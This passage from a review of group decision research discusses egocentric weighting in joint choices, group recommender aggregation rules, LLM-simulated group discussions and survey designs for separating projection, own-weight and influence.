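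People's choices also responded more strongly to the group's travel times than to their own. To see why, suppose Anna and Ben live an hour apart and meet halfway. In a model that includes only Anna's travel time, she seems hardly to mind travelling, because she passed up every restaurant near her home. Including Ben's travel time shows that she was sharing the burden.

But better prediction doesn't show how much weight each person gave to the others, because the data record only where the group went. The researchers also knew where respondents started their latest outing, but had to assume that their companions came from home, when some must have come from work. In a model with separate terms for the respondent's and the companions' journeys, this error would tend to shrink the companions' estimated weight and make the respondent look more influential than she was.

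Arentze (2015), in *Individuals' social preferences in joint activity location choice*, came closer to measuring own-weight. In the experiment, 315 people from a Dutch panel imagined planning an activity with two friends and saw a table of everyone's ratings or travel times. In half the tasks they made the first proposal, and in the other half they responded to a friend's. Since the friends' preferences were in the table, nobody had to guess them, which rules out projection. Arentze's formula for the value of an option is

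U = β₀ × (1 if a friend proposed it) + β₁ × own rating + β₂ × sum of the friends' ratings + β₃ × inequality.

The slides of *Individuals’ Social Preferences in Joint-Activity Choice* give the estimates.

| | Ratings of activities | Minutes of travel |
|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | 0.532 | −0.063 |
| Each friend's outcome | 0.319 | −0.027 |
| Inequality | −1.16 | −0.215 |
| Proposed by a friend | 0.928 | 1.58 |
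| Implied own-weight | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The last row divides the person's own coefficient by the sum of all three people's. Both figures are above one third, so people were moderately egocentric, more so about travel than about enjoyment. Friends' proposals also mattered. A friend's proposal of an activity was worth as much as 1.7 points on the person's own rating, and a friend's proposal of a location was worth 25 minutes of the person's own travel. Some of this may be politeness, or the ease of accepting an existing proposal. People also preferred to spread losses evenly, even when this left the group worse off in total.

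The inequality term makes the implied own-weights harder to interpret. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will avoid both an option that leaves her far behind her friends and one that leaves her far ahead. If a researcher left the term out, avoiding the first option would raise her estimated own-weight and avoiding the second would lower it.

The averages also hide large differences between people. When Arentze allowed for two types of person for each weight, 31 per cent gave almost no weight to their own rating of an activity and 22 per cent gave almost none to their friends' ratings. A person of the more common type for both weights has an own-weight of 0.43. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* warns against fitting theories of individual behaviour to pooled data, since a population whose members all follow one theory can behave collectively as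 if it followed another. If half of a sample had own-weights of 0 and half had 1, a model built on the average of 0.5 would misdescribe everyone.

Lim and colleagues collected group chats in which people in Japan arranged meals on the messaging service LINE, and used a large language model to extract who suggested which restaurant, who liked what, and how egocentric each person was. They measure egocentrism by how strongly someone makes suggestions and how agreeably they respond to other people's. In their short example dialogue, one participant pushes for McDonald's three times and counts as strongly egocentric, but the group picks another restaurant.

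The language model picked up what people stated outright but was less reliable on implicit cues that human readers noticed easily. Even a perfect reading of the chats would not show whether a person who keeps suggesting McDonald's gives other people's tastes too little weight or weighs them fairly but loves McDonald's. Researchers would need ratings as well as chats to tell the difference.

### Recommending something to a group

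A group recommender is software that suggests one restaurant or film to several people, usually by using an aggregation rule to combine their individual ratings. Researchers often evaluate these rules by asking people how fair or satisfying a recommendation is. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of raters. Outside raters, such as Masthoff's students, look at a group's ratings and judge the recommendation. Inside raters belong to the group and judge a recommendation made partly from their own ratings.

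Waterschoot and colleagues had 284 outside raters each judge recommendations for four imaginary groups, each with five members who had rated ten restaurants. The raters scored, on a scale from −3 to 3, how fair the recommendation was, how satisfied the members would be, and whether the members would agree on it.

| How the system chose | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pick in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
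| Highest total | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Protect the worst-off member | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Rule selected separately for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

For the last row, the researchers trained a small language model on 890 earlier judgements by outside raters. The model predicted how people would judge each rule's recommendation, and the system used the rule with the highest predicted rating. This did better than fixed rules mainly in groups split into two camps. Overall, the differences between the rows were modest, and only those for agreement were statistically significant. The similarity of members' tastes had a much larger effect.

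An outside rater has no favourite of her own, so her judgement can't be egocentric. Outsiders are therefore useful for learning what people think is fair, but less useful for predicting what members will accept. If members have an own-weight of 0.6, Anna will think Thai is the better choice for the table, even though an outsider would probably call Italian fair. A system trained on outsiders' judgements would predict that she would be satisfied with Italian. Researchers could detect this problem by using inside raters, provided they compare each member's satisfaction with her own rating as well as with the group's average.

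Group recommenders avoid projection because each member reports only her own tastes. But an egocentric member can still exaggerate. If Anna gives Italian a 1 when she would honestly give it a 6, its average falls from 6.33 to 4.67 and Thai wins with 5.33. Thai also wins under the rule that protects the worst-off member, because Italian's lowest rating is now 1 and Thai's is 3. A majority vote would still choose Italian. So the outside raters preferred two rules that an egocentric member can exploit over majority voting, which she can't. They had no reason to notice this because the ratings they saw were fictitious.

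### Groups of language models

Some researchers now simulate the members as well. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recreated an earlier experiment in which 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader discussed foreign-policy decisions in online chatrooms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played every member, with a personality built from the original survey data. In one task, the members chose between a policy that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody.

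The experimental treatments pushed simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. But in the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agents rarely moved from their first positions. In one group, four advisers favoured the safe policy and one favoured the risky policy. The four repeated their arguments with growing impatience until the fifth gave in, still regretting the lost opportunity. In Aribarg's terms, the fifth adviser conceded without revising. Leaders also usually ended close to where they had begun, whatever their advisers told them.

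In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, these agents would have a susceptibility near zero. The simulation could still predict fairly well, because if a group averages its members' positions, the result is the same whether everyone has a susceptibility of 0 or 0.5. It would be inaccurate for groups in which one stubborn person gradually wins over some pliable ones, as Anna does in the example.

The agents' stubbornness may come from their instructions as much as from the language model. The researchers told them to stay in character and to answer consistently with what they had said before, which is close to asking for low susceptibility. The evidence is also qualitative and comes from selected transcripts.

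In the task about saving lives, final choices in groups of equals varied more among agents (variance 0.203) than among people (0.130), as we would expect if the agents persuaded each other less. In the other two tasks, the agents disagreed less than people did. That doesn't show they were easier to persuade, because in a transcript from one of those tasks, all the agents started with the same cautious view. Zhu and colleagues point out that final answers don't reveal who changed their mind. For a comparison, researchers would need people and agents to answer privately before and during the discussion.

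### What data each model needs

Marcucci and colleagues, who had 53 Italian families choose between homes, describe five ways of surveying a household. Researchers can interview any one member or the member who usually decides, but either way they learn only one person's preferences. They can ask one member to answer for everybody, but her answers mix her own tastes with her guesses about the others' tastes and influence. They can interview the household together, which shows the joint choice but not whose preferences shaped it. Marcucci and colleagues used the fifth method, questioning the members separately and then together. Only this method can measure influence, but it doesn't separate projection from own-weight.

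| Model | What researchers need to record | What they still can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic utility | Own ratings, and each member's weight on each of the others | Own-weight and projection, if they infer the weights from choices made without seeing others' ratings |
| Family influence weights | Separate choices and joint choices | Groups in which everyone is egocentric and groups in which nobody is |
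| Friedkin–Johnsen | Private positions before, during and after discussion, and who listens to whom | The reasons for a member's starting position |
| Arentze's social utility | Proposals by people who can see everyone's ratings | Influence, since no group makes a choice |
| Travel models with group terms | Every member's starting point, and the place chosen | Own-weight and influence |
| Group recommenders | Members' ratings, and their own satisfaction with the result | Strong tastes and exaggerated ones |
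| Simulated groups | Private positions in every round, from agents and from people | Stubbornness from the language model and from its instructions |

A final choice alone cannot identify any of the three. In the dinner example, Anna has an influence of two thirds if her susceptibility is 0.2 and each friend's is 0.8. She has the same influence if nobody discusses anything, the group averages its scores, and her own-weight is 1 while each friend's is 0.

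To separate them, researchers can measure the steps in the order they happen. Before any discussion, they can work out projection and own-weight from people's own ratings, their guesses about the others' ratings and their private scores for the group, as with the fair but mistaken chooser.

After a discussion, the members score the options privately once more. If everyone listens equally and positions have settled, each person's susceptibility is

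s = (starting position − final position) / (starting position − group's final average).

For Anna this is (3 − 2.6)/(3 − 1), or 0.2, and for Ben it is (−3 − 0.2)/(−3 − 1), or 0.8. The formula is undefined for anyone who starts at the final average, just as the weight of advice is undefined when two people begin with the same estimate.

Finally, the group chooses under a rule that the researchers set and vary. If groups that average and groups that vote start with similar private scores but choose differently, the rule caused the difference. Researchers can also use the size of that difference to test the fitted own-weights, because the karaoke example shows how high they must be before a vote produces a different choice from an average.
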